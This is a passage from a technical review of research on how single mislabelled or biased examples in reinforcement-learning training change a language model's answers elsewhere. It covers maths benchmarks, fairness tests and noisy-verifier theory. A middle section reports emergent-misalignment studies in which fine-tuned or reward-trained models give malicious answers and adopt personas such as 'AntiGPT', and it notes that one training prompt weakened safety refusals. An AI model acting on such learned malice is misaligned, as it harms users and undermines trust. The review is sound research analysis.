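The ranking rests on one model, one problem and apparently one run per label, and some of the differences are too small to interpret. The untrained model scored 36.0 per cent on MATH500 in its published form and 39.6 per cent when the training software saved it at a higher numerical precision. The paper also gives two peak scores for training with the stored label, 74.0 and 74.8 per cent. The 1.4-point gap between the labels 12.8 and 12.7 is therefore meaningless. The 7.4-point gap between the labels 4 and 929725 is about twice the size of the precision effect, so it is more likely to be real, but a few repeated runs would have made this much clearer.

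The scores are also peak values. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and, for this comparison, reported the best result on each benchmark separately, so the two figures in a row can come from different checkpoints. Peak scores are a poor measure of damage because they leave out any later decline. With the entropy bonus alone, accuracy on MATH500 jumped within 20 steps and then fell quickly to zero as the output became random. The run with 929725 may also have ended badly, since it had no rewards to stabilise the policy. The 57.0 per cent for the label 4 may come from an early checkpoint, before most rollouts ended in 4, in which case the finished model would have been worse.

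The surprising peak for the entropy bonus is reproducible. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang repeated the run with the original code, and accuracy rose from 39.8 to 63.8 per cent, although the peak came at step 60.

Training without a reward, or with an absurd one, can add more than 20 points, and much of that gain comes from format. Only about 60 per cent of the untrained model's responses to MATH500 had a final answer in the box that the grader reads, and as many as 40 per cent ended in repetition. After 60 steps with the stored label, 97 per cent had a boxed answer. When Wang and colleagues instead rewarded any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong, accuracy rose to 65.4 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for the stored label. Only 7.4 points of the total 36.8-point gain therefore depended on what the label was.

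This kind of format correction involves more than moving an existing answer into a box. Even when the researchers had a second language model accept a correct answer anywhere in the response, the untrained model scored only 35.8 per cent, because it often failed to reach the correct answer at all. A reward for the label 4 could help with this, since a rollout must reach a readable final answer before it can match the label.

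Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, and argue that most of them reported scores for the untrained models well below those from official or standardised evaluations. They argue that better prompts and sampling settings might therefore have produced similar gains without any training. Wang and colleagues' results lend this some support. When they put the wind problem and a model-written solution into the prompt of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent after training on the problem. The prompt was a weaker substitute for training in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached only 59.0 per cent with it.

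A low baseline exaggerates what one example can add, but this complaint applies less strongly to the label test. Every run in that test started from the same model and used the same grader, so a low baseline can't easily explain why one label did worse than another.

### Other problems and other models

Wang and colleagues trained the small model on 14 problems, one at a time. Twelve of them raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points. The other two almost never produced a reward, one because it was too hard and the other because its label was accidentally wrong. The dataset gave 4/5 as the answer to a question about a folded sheet of paper, but the correct answer was 2/3.

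Accuracy peaked at 54.0 per cent with the mislabelled problem and 45.0 per cent with the hard one. Nobody could have told from these scores which problem had the wrong label. When the wind problem was labelled 929725, accuracy peaked at 64.4 per cent, so the peaks of three runs with few or no rewards differed by up to 19 points. The prompt evidently matters a lot even when the label has no effect, so comparisons between labels are reliable only on the same prompt.

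Even training on a reachable label can improve accuracy little more than rewarding format does. When the researchers cut the wind problem down to its last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, accuracy reached 65.4 per cent, the same as with the format reward. They suspect that the longer problem helped more because it leaves room for more varied reasoning.

The label seems to have mattered much less for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from a different family. Training on the wind problem raised its MATH500 accuracy from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent, and its performance began to decline within 200 steps in almost every set-up. Ten steps with the entropy bonus alone raised accuracy to 47.8 per cent, so on this evidence the label added nothing.

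Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found a similar divide when they trained two other models on single examples for 300 steps. Training on one maths problem raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 40.8 per cent to between 58.7 and 65.2 per cent, depending on the problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy stayed within about two points of its original 32.5 per cent, though training on the full dataset raised it to 38.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that one example is enough only when the model can already solve problems of that kind, even if it needs several attempts.

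Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the benchmark before. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60 per cent of a MATH500 problem, it completed the text word for word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Llama. But training on one logic puzzle also raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2 to as much as 69.2 per cent on a set of questions about newly defined operations, none of which either model could complete word for word. So memorised questions may inflate the MATH500 gains, but training on a single example can raise accuracy without them.

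Wu and colleagues also trained each model on a puzzle that it initially solved in only 1 of 16 attempts. Both models learned it within a few dozen steps, then improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types. Wang and colleagues' model initially wrote 12.8 at about the same rate, so it seems that a model can readily learn a label that matches one rollout in sixteen.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a broad collection of reasoning tasks, training on one puzzle lowered both models' accuracy by two to five points, whereas training on the full set of puzzles raised it by at least ten. Wu and colleagues were not using deliberately wrong labels here, so a drop after one-example training doesn't by itself show that a wrong label caused it. Showing that requires a comparison run with the correct label on the same example. Neither team repeated the four-label test on a second model.

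### One biased example

Labels can also affect how a model reasons about people. In *It Takes One to Bias Them All* (2026), Deng, Zhu, Shi, Scott and Mihalcea trained language models with GRPO on a single biased example. This induced stereotyped reasoning, which spread to other social attributes, categories and benchmarks. Susceptibility depended on how likely biased output was before training.

That dependence is expected from the algebra, since a label can reinforce only answers the policy already produces. This gives maths problems some accidental protection that multiple-choice questions lack, because when there are only a few options, the policy will nearly always pick the wrongly labelled one some of the time.

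The wide spread contrasts with Wu and colleagues' results on logic puzzles, where the improvement stayed within one type of puzzle. Safety training can also be fragile. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that training on one prompt had weakened refusals across categories of harmful requests in 15 language models.

### Fairness scores and a single cue

How serious such a change is depends partly on what the benchmarks measure. In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, an overlapping team (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026) showed that one example can also move fairness scores in the other direction. They used a correctly labelled question from BBQ, a popular test of social bias. A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups, such as a pensioner and a student, and asks which of them is bad with computers. The options are the two people and "not enough information",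 which is correct in the half of the benchmark where the text doesn't contain the answer. In the other half, it does.

Qwen 2.5 7B scored 79.9 per cent on BBQ before fine-tuning. The researchers trained it separately on each of eight examples, and its score rose to between 87.8 and 92.9 per cent, mostly within the first few dozen steps. When they instead put one example in the prompt and did no training, it scored 99.0 per cent, above the 96.1 per cent scored by the developer's instruction-tuned version. In their summary, the researchers present the 99.0 and 92.9 per cent scores as results for the same example. According to their detailed results, however, the example in the prompt was the one that had produced the lowest score in training, 87.8 per cent.

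The next table gives BBQ scores for five models, using that example throughout.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on one example | Same example in prompt | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9 | 87.8 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.0 | 96.4 | 68.6 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 76.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 54.8 | 45.3 |

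Random guessing among three options would score about 33 per cent, so a score of 0 or 6 per cent can't be a measure of prejudice. Most likely, those models failed to give an answer the grader could read, since the test required them to put their reasoning and chosen letter inside separate markers. As with MATH500, a large part of the gain probably comes from better formatting.

Deng, Arif and colleagues argue that tests like BBQ measure a single structural cue. On their account, one example teaches the model to choose "not enough information" when the text doesn't point to anyone in particular. The rule works equally well for questions about age, religion or nationality because it doesn't depend on the groups involved. The team traced the improvement to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which contains the same remarks about missing evidence in every category. Shuffling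 the options didn't remove the effect, so the model hadn't simply learned to pick a particular letter.

Scores on other fairness benchmarks rose too, though unevenly. For Qwen 2.5, the average over the eight training examples went from 40.4 to 83.0 per cent on genMO, but only from 27.6 to 39.8 per cent on StereoSet.

The objection is a convincing criticism of the benchmarks, but the cue still has some value. A model that always chose "not enough information" would fail the half of BBQ in which the text contains the answer. To do well on the full benchmark, a model has to detect whether there is any evidence, which is a useful habit. A high score is still weak evidence of how the model would write a job reference or rank applicants, where it usually can't abstain.

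The same objection applies to results that show a model becoming more biased. If one example can teach a model to abstain, another could teach it to stop abstaining, which would lower its fairness scores even if its associations with each group had hardly changed. *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that monitors a model's reasoning as it is written and uses a preference for a stereotyped answer over "not enough information" as a warning sign. The paper treats this preference only as a proxy for bias, because the evidence sometimes supports the stereotyped answer.

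The change could still be shallow even though it appears on several benchmarks, since the abstention rule also carried over from one benchmark to others. The stereotyped reasoning in *It Takes One to Bias Them All* is harder to explain as a shallow change, because a model that had only stopped abstaining could choose an answer without citing a stereotype. Tests in which the model writes freely instead of choosing from a list would help distinguish a shallow change from a deeper one, though the effect on someone the model wrongly singles out is the same either way.

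## Why one example changes answers to other prompts

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that changes its answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others. The changes to other answers are usually tiny. A short calculation approximates their size and direction, and helps explain how training on one biased question can affect answers about quite different people.

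### The influence formula

Suppose the policy $\pi$ writes a rollout $y$ to the training prompt $x$, and the rollout gets an advantage $A$. Leaving out clipping, the KL penalty and the optimiser's rescaling, this rollout moves the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last term is the gradient, a list with one number per weight, which gives how quickly the log-probability of $y$ rises as that weight increases. If the step is small, the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by about

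$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,A\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x'),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) used this kind of approximation to study how learning one response changes a model's other responses.

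In a small example, a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and one rollout has the gradient (3, 1). This rollout is the only one of eight that matches a wrong label, so its advantage is +2.65. The table shows what happens to three answers to other prompts.

| Gradient of the other answer | Inner product with (3, 1) | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
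| (2, 1) | 7 | +0.19 | 20% more likely |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | 0 | none |
| (−2, 1) | −5 | −0.13 | 12% less likely |

If the rollout had a negative advantage instead, the answer in the top row would become less likely and the one in the bottom row more likely.

A GRPO step averages these contributions over the whole group. For rewards of 0 or 1, the earlier formula for the update from a single prompt gives

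$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,\sigma\,(\bar K_+ - \bar K_-)$$

where $\bar K_+$ is the average inner product with the rewarded rollouts, $\bar K_-$ is the average with the others, and $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. An answer to another prompt becomes more likely if its gradient has more in common with the rewarded rollouts than with the unrewarded ones. Anything that both sets of rollouts share equally, such as the language they are in, cancels out. And if a flipped label reverses all the marks in a group, it reverses the influence on every other prompt too.

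### When the influence is large

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the influence into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's current prediction and the token it is learning. If the model already predicts that token with near certainty, it learns little from the example, so its answers to other prompts change little. The second depends on the model's current prediction for the other prompt, because an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. The third is similarity, which is high if the model's scores for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. The influence is therefore large when similarity is high and the model is still unsure about both answers.

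Ren illustrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one update on a picture of a 4, the network gave a higher probability to the answer "4" for that picture and for a picture of a 9, which looks similar. Its prediction for a picture of a 0 hardly changed. So a correct label for one picture made the network slightly worse at another. Ren and Sutherland hypothesise that something similar could cause hallucinations in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training response to a different one.

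In language models, some of one example's influence on other prompts doesn't depend on what those prompts are about. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) adapts the formula to reinforcement learning and isolates the part of the influence that comes from the model's final layer. This layer takes a feature vector, which is a list of numbers summarising the text so far, and turns it into a score for each possible next token. If the feature vectors of different texts never point in opposing directions, this part of the update pushes up the rewarded token's score more than any other token's, whatever the other prompt is about. Tomihari measured an average similarity between feature vectors of 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarities in the second model varied widely,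 with some as low as 0.04.

If this part dominated, the model that learned to answer 12.8 to the wind problem would have started answering 12.8 to every problem. Instead, its accuracy on other problems kept rising, so the rest of the network must distinguish between prompts well enough to outweigh the effect.

Two prompts can also have similar gradients even if they look unrelated to a reader. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that wrote strings of numbers or syllables and learned from a judge's scores. The judge had a hidden trait unrelated to the strings, and the trained models tended to move towards that trait. With a Llama model and syllables, this happened in 40 of the 42 combinations tested. A judge's graded scores carry more information than a mark of right or wrong, so a single wrong label would probably transmit much less. Still, a reader can't reliably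 guess from the training prompt which other answers will change.

The formula applies to one small step, but one-example runs can last 2,000 steps, and the gradients change along the way. The approximation can hold for longer if the weights stay close to where they started. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning with an explicit penalty on distance from the original weights behaves as if a fixed set of such inner products governed it. In the wind-problem run that ended in a jumble of languages, the weights had presumably moved well beyond that range.

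### Pulling back from the wrong label

Correctly labelled examples also influence the model's answer to a wrongly labelled one. Ren trained a small network to sort artificial data into three classes and tracked its prediction for individual examples. For a hard example, whose label disagreed with its most likely class, the prediction first moved towards that class and only later towards the label. At first, similar examples with accurate labels affected the prediction more than the example's own label did. Once the network had learned those examples, its predictions for them were close to their labels, so they stopped having much effect. The prediction for the hard example was still far from its wrong label, so that label eventually determined the prediction.

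This was supervised training over many passes through the data, but much the same happens in GRPO. When every rollout for a correctly labelled prompt is right, all the advantages are zero and the prompt stops changing the weights. A wrongly labelled prompt keeps changing them as long as only some rollouts match its label. One-example training has no neighbouring examples to delay the shift towards the wrong label.

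None of this explains why questions about different social groups should produce similar gradients. Three accounts of what these prompts have in common are plausible, and more than one may be true.

### Behaviour the model already has

The simplest explanation is that training makes the model more likely to do something it could already do, such as looking for evidence before naming a culprit or falling back on a stereotype. If so, the example doesn't need to contain enough information to teach the behaviour from scratch.

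Putting an example in the prompt, which changes no weights, often has a similar effect to training on it. Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher on the BBQ bias test with one example in its prompt than after any of the eight training runs. Most of the gains from training also came within a few dozen steps, which seems too fast for a model to build a complex skill from right-or-wrong marks.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that they could recover more than 99 per cent of the gains in reasoning performance from the single most important component of the weight update. If most of the improvement lies along one direction, training on one suitable example might be enough to find that direction. This could be tested by comparing the direction found by training on one problem with the direction found by training on a full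 dataset.

The evidence from prompting is mixed, though. Mistral 7B improved far less on BBQ when it was given an example in its prompt than when it was trained on that example. Prompting can show that a model is already capable of a behaviour, but not that training produces the behaviour through the same mechanism.

If this account is right, a wrong label will change answers to other prompts when the behaviour it rewards is already fairly common, both on the training prompt and elsewhere. *It Takes One to Bias Them All* found that a model's susceptibility depended on how likely biased output was before training, which fits this prediction. A wrong answer that the policy very rarely produces at first should have little effect on other prompts, even if the policy eventually learns to give it every time.

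The account would be weakened if training on one example produced a behaviour that no amount of sampling or prompting could draw out of the original model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a setting where researchers can look for such behaviour. They first trained a model on chains of simple symbol rewrites, so they knew exactly what it had seen and could check each step it wrote. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers, and report that new strategies do emerge. Reinforcement learning can therefore probably produce new behaviour, but training on a single example may still only bring out existing behaviour.

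A more serious gap in the account is that it doesn't explain why answers to other prompts change. A model could satisfy a biased label by changing only its answer to that one question. It may already be capable of both the narrow change and the broad one, so something else has to explain why the broad one happens.

### A persona or other general feature

One example may change answers to other prompts because the narrow behaviour and the broad one depend on the same internal feature. OpenAI found evidence for this in research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do something bad in one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. In the original case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

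Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this with bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions per subject and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers. To measure how far the misalignment spread, they asked 44 unrelated or loosely related questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. For every subject, including maths and science, training on incorrect answers led to misalignment and training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

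The team then compared GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, each active on relatively few texts. They searched the 2.1 million features for those that had become more active and that changed the model's behaviour when the researchers turned them up or down.

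The most influential feature was one the researchers call "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm. The researchers think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning can make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character, which also makes the other things such a character would say more likely.

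#### Rewarding bad advice

That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies thousands of bad answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They used insecure code and bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. One AI grader rewarded inaccurate responses and another rewarded accurate ones.

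The models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the researchers reported results from the last checkpoint at which fewer than 5 per cent of responses were incoherent. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". The models rewarded for accuracy did this much less often.

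A reward is just a number, so it contains no bad advice for the model to copy. The researchers therefore suspect that the training draws on a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already has. Misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data, although safety training made no clear difference in the supervised experiments. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own output, which is consistent with the algebra of GRPO.

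These runs show that wrong rewards can have broad effects, but they don't show that one wrong label can, because the grader applied the same perverse standard to every prompt. The feature analysis also didn't cover the reinforcement-learning runs, so the evidence linking the toxic persona feature to o3-mini's behaviour is mainly the similar results and the personas in its reasoning.

#### How much bad data it takes

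Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues returned to supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o to see how many bad examples were needed to cause misalignment, mixing correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with insecure code it took 75 per cent. With 5 per cent incorrect answers, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment.

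So a model can change internally before the change shows in its answers. But 5 per cent of 6,000 is 300 examples, far more than one.

The effect was also easy to reverse. The researchers fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. Misalignment almost disappeared within 35 steps of four examples each, leaving one ambiguous answer. (The paper's text gives the total as 120 examples and its summary table gives 200, while 35 steps of four make 140, but the order of magnitude is the same.) Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5 per cent. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject seem to suppress the spread of misalignment more than they undo what the model learned from the insecure code.

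These recovery runs also used supervised training. If reinforcement learning behaves the same way, a modest number of correct labels could remove a wrong label's effects on other prompts without correcting the model's answer to the original prompt.

#### Which labels a persona would spread

If a persona carries the effect, the labels that influence the most other answers will be those that reward something typical of a particular character or attitude, such as a prejudiced answer or dangerous advice. A typing error that turns 210 into 2010 would influence fewer, because no sort of person is especially likely to give that answer. The results for wrong maths answers show that the subject needn't be a moral one, but those models were trained on thousands of mistakes, and a single mistake doesn't form a pattern as thousands do.

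General features other than a persona could also spread the effect of training to unrelated prompts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates a strong bias in a model's activations, visible even in the first few tokens of random text. Adding that bias to the activations makes the model produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. Narrow training can thus change how a model processes text unrelated to the training subject.

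The persona account would be hard to defend if a model became broadly biased after training on one example but none of these features grew more active, or if turning them down did not reduce the bias. Another useful test would be to ask the 44 questions of the model that learned to answer 4 to the wind problem. A rise in malicious answers would suggest that even a single, morally neutral wrong label can strengthen a persona.

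### Reasoning patterns in the rollout

The bias may instead spread through the reasoning before the answer. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so rewarding a biased answer also reinforces the argument for it, and the argument may apply to many other questions.

In *Wait, am I Being Fair?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a form of reasoning that could carry the effect of one example to other prompts. They call it deductive stereotyping: a model applies a statistical generalisation about a group to an individual. For instance, it might reason that older people are often less comfortable with computers, that one of the two people in the question is a pensioner, and that the pensioner must therefore be the one who is bad with them. A model can reason this way about any group if it has absorbed a generalisation about that group. The paper does not test the effect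 of training labels. But inserting well-chosen phrases into models' reasoning improved fairness on several benchmarks and in open-ended writing, so changes to the reasoning can affect answers on many subjects at once.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that shared reasoning transmits rewards and penalties between responses, though only within a single prompt. The researchers sampled eight responses to each maths problem in a set and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. They made one GRPO update on each problem, starting from the original weights every time, and measured how the update changed the likelihood of each correct response. Some correct responses became barely more likely, and others became less likely, despite their positive advantages.

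The penalties on the wrong rollouts were largely responsible. When the researchers removed them, the correct rollouts gained much more, several times as much on many of the problems where they had gained least. The penalties did harm mainly when a wrong rollout was nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format, and so shared many steps with the correct rollouts. The tokens whose penalties did the most harm often coincided with key steps in the correct reasoning. However, removing all penalties lowered average performance by 1.3 per cent compared with ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the harmful tokens worked better.

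When a label is wrong, training penalizes correct rollouts, including sound steps that other problems also need. According to the influence formula, correct solutions to those problems should become less likely if their gradients are similar enough to those of the penalized rollouts.

This account would also explain the wind-problem results, because the label 12.8 rewarded sound working and the label 4 did not. It fits the finding that training on one logic puzzle helped only with puzzles of the same type, since a method for one type is of little use for another.

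How far a wrong label's effect spreads, then, depends on how the policy reaches the wrong answer. The effect should spread widely if the label rewards a shortcut that applies to many prompts, such as guessing from a stereotype, but not if it rewards a slip specific to a single calculation. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same wrong label, rewarding one copy only when it reached the answer through a general shortcut and the other only when it made an isolated slip. If both copies changed equally on other prompts, the reasoning behind the wrong answer would not explain the spread.

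Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o became misaligned after learning from bad answers that had no separate chain of thought. The models in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* picked up traits from scores on strings of numbers and syllables, which contain no argument.

A reasoning pattern can also become more common because it earns rewards on many prompts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. In the toy model from the blog post *Physics of RL*, varied training is one such pressure. If the training is varied enough, reasoning aimed at getting rewards can become dominant even if it is rare at first.

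When a model is trained on a single example, a general habit of stereotyping earns the same reward as a narrow habit of giving one particular answer. Training therefore doesn't favour the general habit, and any spread to other prompts is a side effect of shared weights. Training doesn't discourage the general habit either, whereas in a larger dataset it would lose reward on every correctly labelled question that it led the model to get wrong.

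## One wrong label among thousands of right ones

When Wang and colleagues trained on the wind problem alone, each step produced 1,024 rollouts for the same prompt, so a run of 2,000 steps graded about 2 million rollouts against one label. Zhu and Kang's maths runs also used 1,024 rollouts per step, but spread them across 64 problems, with 16 rollouts each. Over three passes through the dataset, each label was used to grade only 48 rollouts.

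| Training run | Problems | Rollouts graded by each label | Label's share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, wind problem, 2,000 steps | 1 | 2,048,000 | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, full set, 2,000 steps | 1,209 | about 1,700 | 0.08% |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries, ten passes | 600 | 160 | 0.17% |
| Zhu and Kang, maths, three passes | 12,769 | 48 | 0.008% |

A label in the first run is used about 43,000 times as much as one in the last. One-example training works quickly, but not quickly enough to make up for that difference. Each label in Zhu and Kang's maths run gets 48 rollouts over the whole run, less than 5 per cent of the number in one step on the wind problem. Twenty steps on the wind problem use more than 400 times as many rollouts as that label gets, and the model needed up to 100 steps to settle on the answer 12.8.

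### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train a model on a large, correctly labelled dataset, train it again with one label wrong, and compare the two models. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Gupta and Joshi's main table of training experiments with verifier errors lists 16 studies, and none introduced a single wrong label into a large dataset. Their survey covers work up to September 2026, though it may have missed studies that describe the problem in other terms.

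Benchmark scores would be almost useless for measuring the effect of a single wrong label. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the same model four times on clean rewards with different random seeds, and the final scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A wrong label would cause the same kind of variation as a new seed, because once it changes the weights even slightly, the policy samples different rollouts and every later update differs too. A difference in score between runs with and without the wrong label therefore wouldn't show that the label's content mattered.

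A workable experiment would measure the effect on the mislabelled prompts themselves. Researchers could pick 20 unrelated problems from a set of 10,000 and mislabel a random half of them in each of several runs. After training, they would measure how likely the policy is to give each wrong answer, both to that problem and to similar ones. Each problem would act as its own control across runs, and the noise rate would be only 0.1 per cent.

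### What the theory predicts

Without a direct test, theory offers some guidance. Rad and colleagues extend their equation for GRPO to a verifier that makes random errors, and combine its two error rates into one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

$J$ is the probability that the verifier rewards a good response minus the probability that it rewards a bad one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong.

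If $b$ is the probability that the policy gives a bad response to a prompt, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[b(1-b)]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. (When $J$ is 1, $\sigma$ equals $\sqrt{b(1-b)}$, which gives the exponent of 3/2 in the simpler equation.) Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is positive, bad responses die out. If it is negative, they take over. If it is zero, the policy drifts in no consistent direction.

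Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", because as long as $J$ is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. But the delay can be long. Suppose a policy starts out giving good responses half the time, and the verifier wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good responses but makes no other errors, so $J$ is 0.9. By their equation, reducing bad responses to 1 per cent takes about twice as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 0.1 per cent takes more than five times as long. With a perfect verifier, rewards become nearly uniform as the policy improves, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives each remaining mistake a large penalty. False negatives keep the rewards varied, so the penalty doesn't grow in this way.

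The team tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for two passes. Accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. But a real run ends before the policy trained on noisy rewards catches up with the one trained on clean rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model reached 20.8 per cent accuracy with clean rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, it reached 16.0 per cent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent when most were false positives. A KL penalty makes the loss permanent because the policy settles at a point that depends on $J$.

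#### Average J and the J of one prompt

The error rates in Rad and colleagues' equation are for a single prompt. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 questions with two possible answers each, and one label is flipped. For the mislabelled question, the verifier rejects every good response and rewards every bad one, so $J$ is −1. Across the whole dataset, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.0001. Using those rates instead would give a $J$ of 0.9998, and the theory would seem to predict that the flip hardly matters.

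For a question with many possible answers, a wrong reference answer still makes the false-negative rate 1, but the false-positive rate is only the share of bad responses that match the label, so $J$ is minus that share. In the earlier group, five rollouts ended in 210, one in 190 and two in other wrong answers. A label of 190 matches a third of the bad responses, so $J$ is −1/3. A label of 2010 matches none, so $J$ is zero, which is the inactive case Yang and colleagues describe.

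The average is a fair guide to habits that all the prompts teach, such as checking one's arithmetic or putting the answer in a box. For these habits, the flipped label cancels the contribution of one correct label, and 9,998 remain. The single-prompt value of −1 applies to the policy's answer to the mislabelled question. Training pushes that answer the wrong way every time the prompt comes up, though three visits may not push it very far.

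### Flipping rewards at random

The best-known evidence that models tolerate noise comes from experiments that flip rewards at random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. For each question, they reversed the rewards of all its rollouts with a chosen probability. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average.

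With 40 per cent of questions flipped, $J$ is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent. Without flips, it peaked at 75.85 per cent. At 50 per cent, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

Most of the gain of about 70 points didn't need correct labels, which makes the loss of under four points more significant than it looks. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded stock phrases such as "First, I need to", accuracy still peaked at 70.21 per cent before declining. So checking the answers added less than six points to the peak, and flipping 40 per cent of questions removed about two-thirds of that. This comparison is rough, since the model may have learned something from the phrase rewards that it doesn't learn from correctness rewards.

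The flips also had little chance to accumulate. Lv and colleagues report the first 150 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. At 128 questions a step, they cover about 19,000 questions, a third of the dataset, so the model would have trained on each question at most once, with four rollouts.

Plesner and colleagues repeated their problems many times but redrew the flips at each visit. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, and the reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. When they flipped all the results for a prompt with probability $p$, the expected advantage of a rollout with a clean advantage of $A$ was

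$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

so at 20 per cent the average push shrinks to 60 per cent of its normal size but still points the right way. The model's score stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0 per cent at noise rates up to 20 per cent, and was 2.0 points lower at 30 per cent. It fell substantially at 40 per cent and above. The 95 per cent confidence interval at a noise rate of 20 per cent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment can't rule out a modest cost.

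When label flips are redrawn each time a prompt comes up, later passes mostly correct them. If a prompt comes up three times and each visit has a 20 per cent chance of a flip, the chance that all three labels are wrong is 0.8 per cent. If 20 per cent of the stored answers are wrong, however, the label is wrong on all three visits for 20 per cent of the prompts.

#### Whole groups and single rollouts

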